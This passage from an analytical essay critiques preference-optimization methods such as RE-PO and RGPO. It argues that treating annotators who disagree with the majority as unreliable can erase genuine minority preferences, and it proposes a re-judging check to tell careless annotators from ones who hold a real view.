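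Suppose 100 annotators never make mistakes and agree on four-fifths of pairs. On the rest, 90 always prefer the shorter answer and 10 always prefer the longer one. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training predicts that the shorter answer will win 90% of the time on those pairs. The best fit under RE-PO's assumptions treats the 90 as always right and the 10 as right only 80% of the time. It predicts that the shorter answer will always win, so the minority's votes have no effect on the prediction. If the split were 60 to 40, however, the best fit would treat all the annotators as fully reliable and predict that the shorter answer wins 60% of the time.

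This could easily happen with real data. Length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified in MultiPref, so some of the annotators that RE-PO and RGPO treat as less reliable may just prefer shorter or longer answers than most people do. The tests wouldn't reveal the harm, because they measure how often a language model prefers the policy's answers, not how well the policy serves people with different tastes.

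The problem remains despite the researchers' replies. *Robust Preference Optimization* argues that genuine disagreement acts as noise for an algorithm that learns a single set of preferences. If so, that is as much a reason to learn more than one set as to discount the minority. Huang and colleagues say their estimated true preference is a statistical summary of conflicting labels and is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But RGPO still trains on that single estimate and scores annotators by how often their labels match it.

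Xu and colleagues assume that people share an intention and that errors usually come from outside influences on it, such as distraction or tampering. This assumption rules out lasting differences of opinion. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when noise is systematic, and a minority's preferences would look like systematic noise.

Before reducing the influence of an annotator who disagrees with the majority, a developer could ask them to judge some of the disputed pairs again, with the sides swapped and without saying that the pairs are repeats. An annotator who picks different answers the second time was probably careless or indifferent. One who picks the same answers may have a shallow habit, such as always choosing the longer answer, or a considered view that the reward model should learn. Asking for their reasons could help to tell which.
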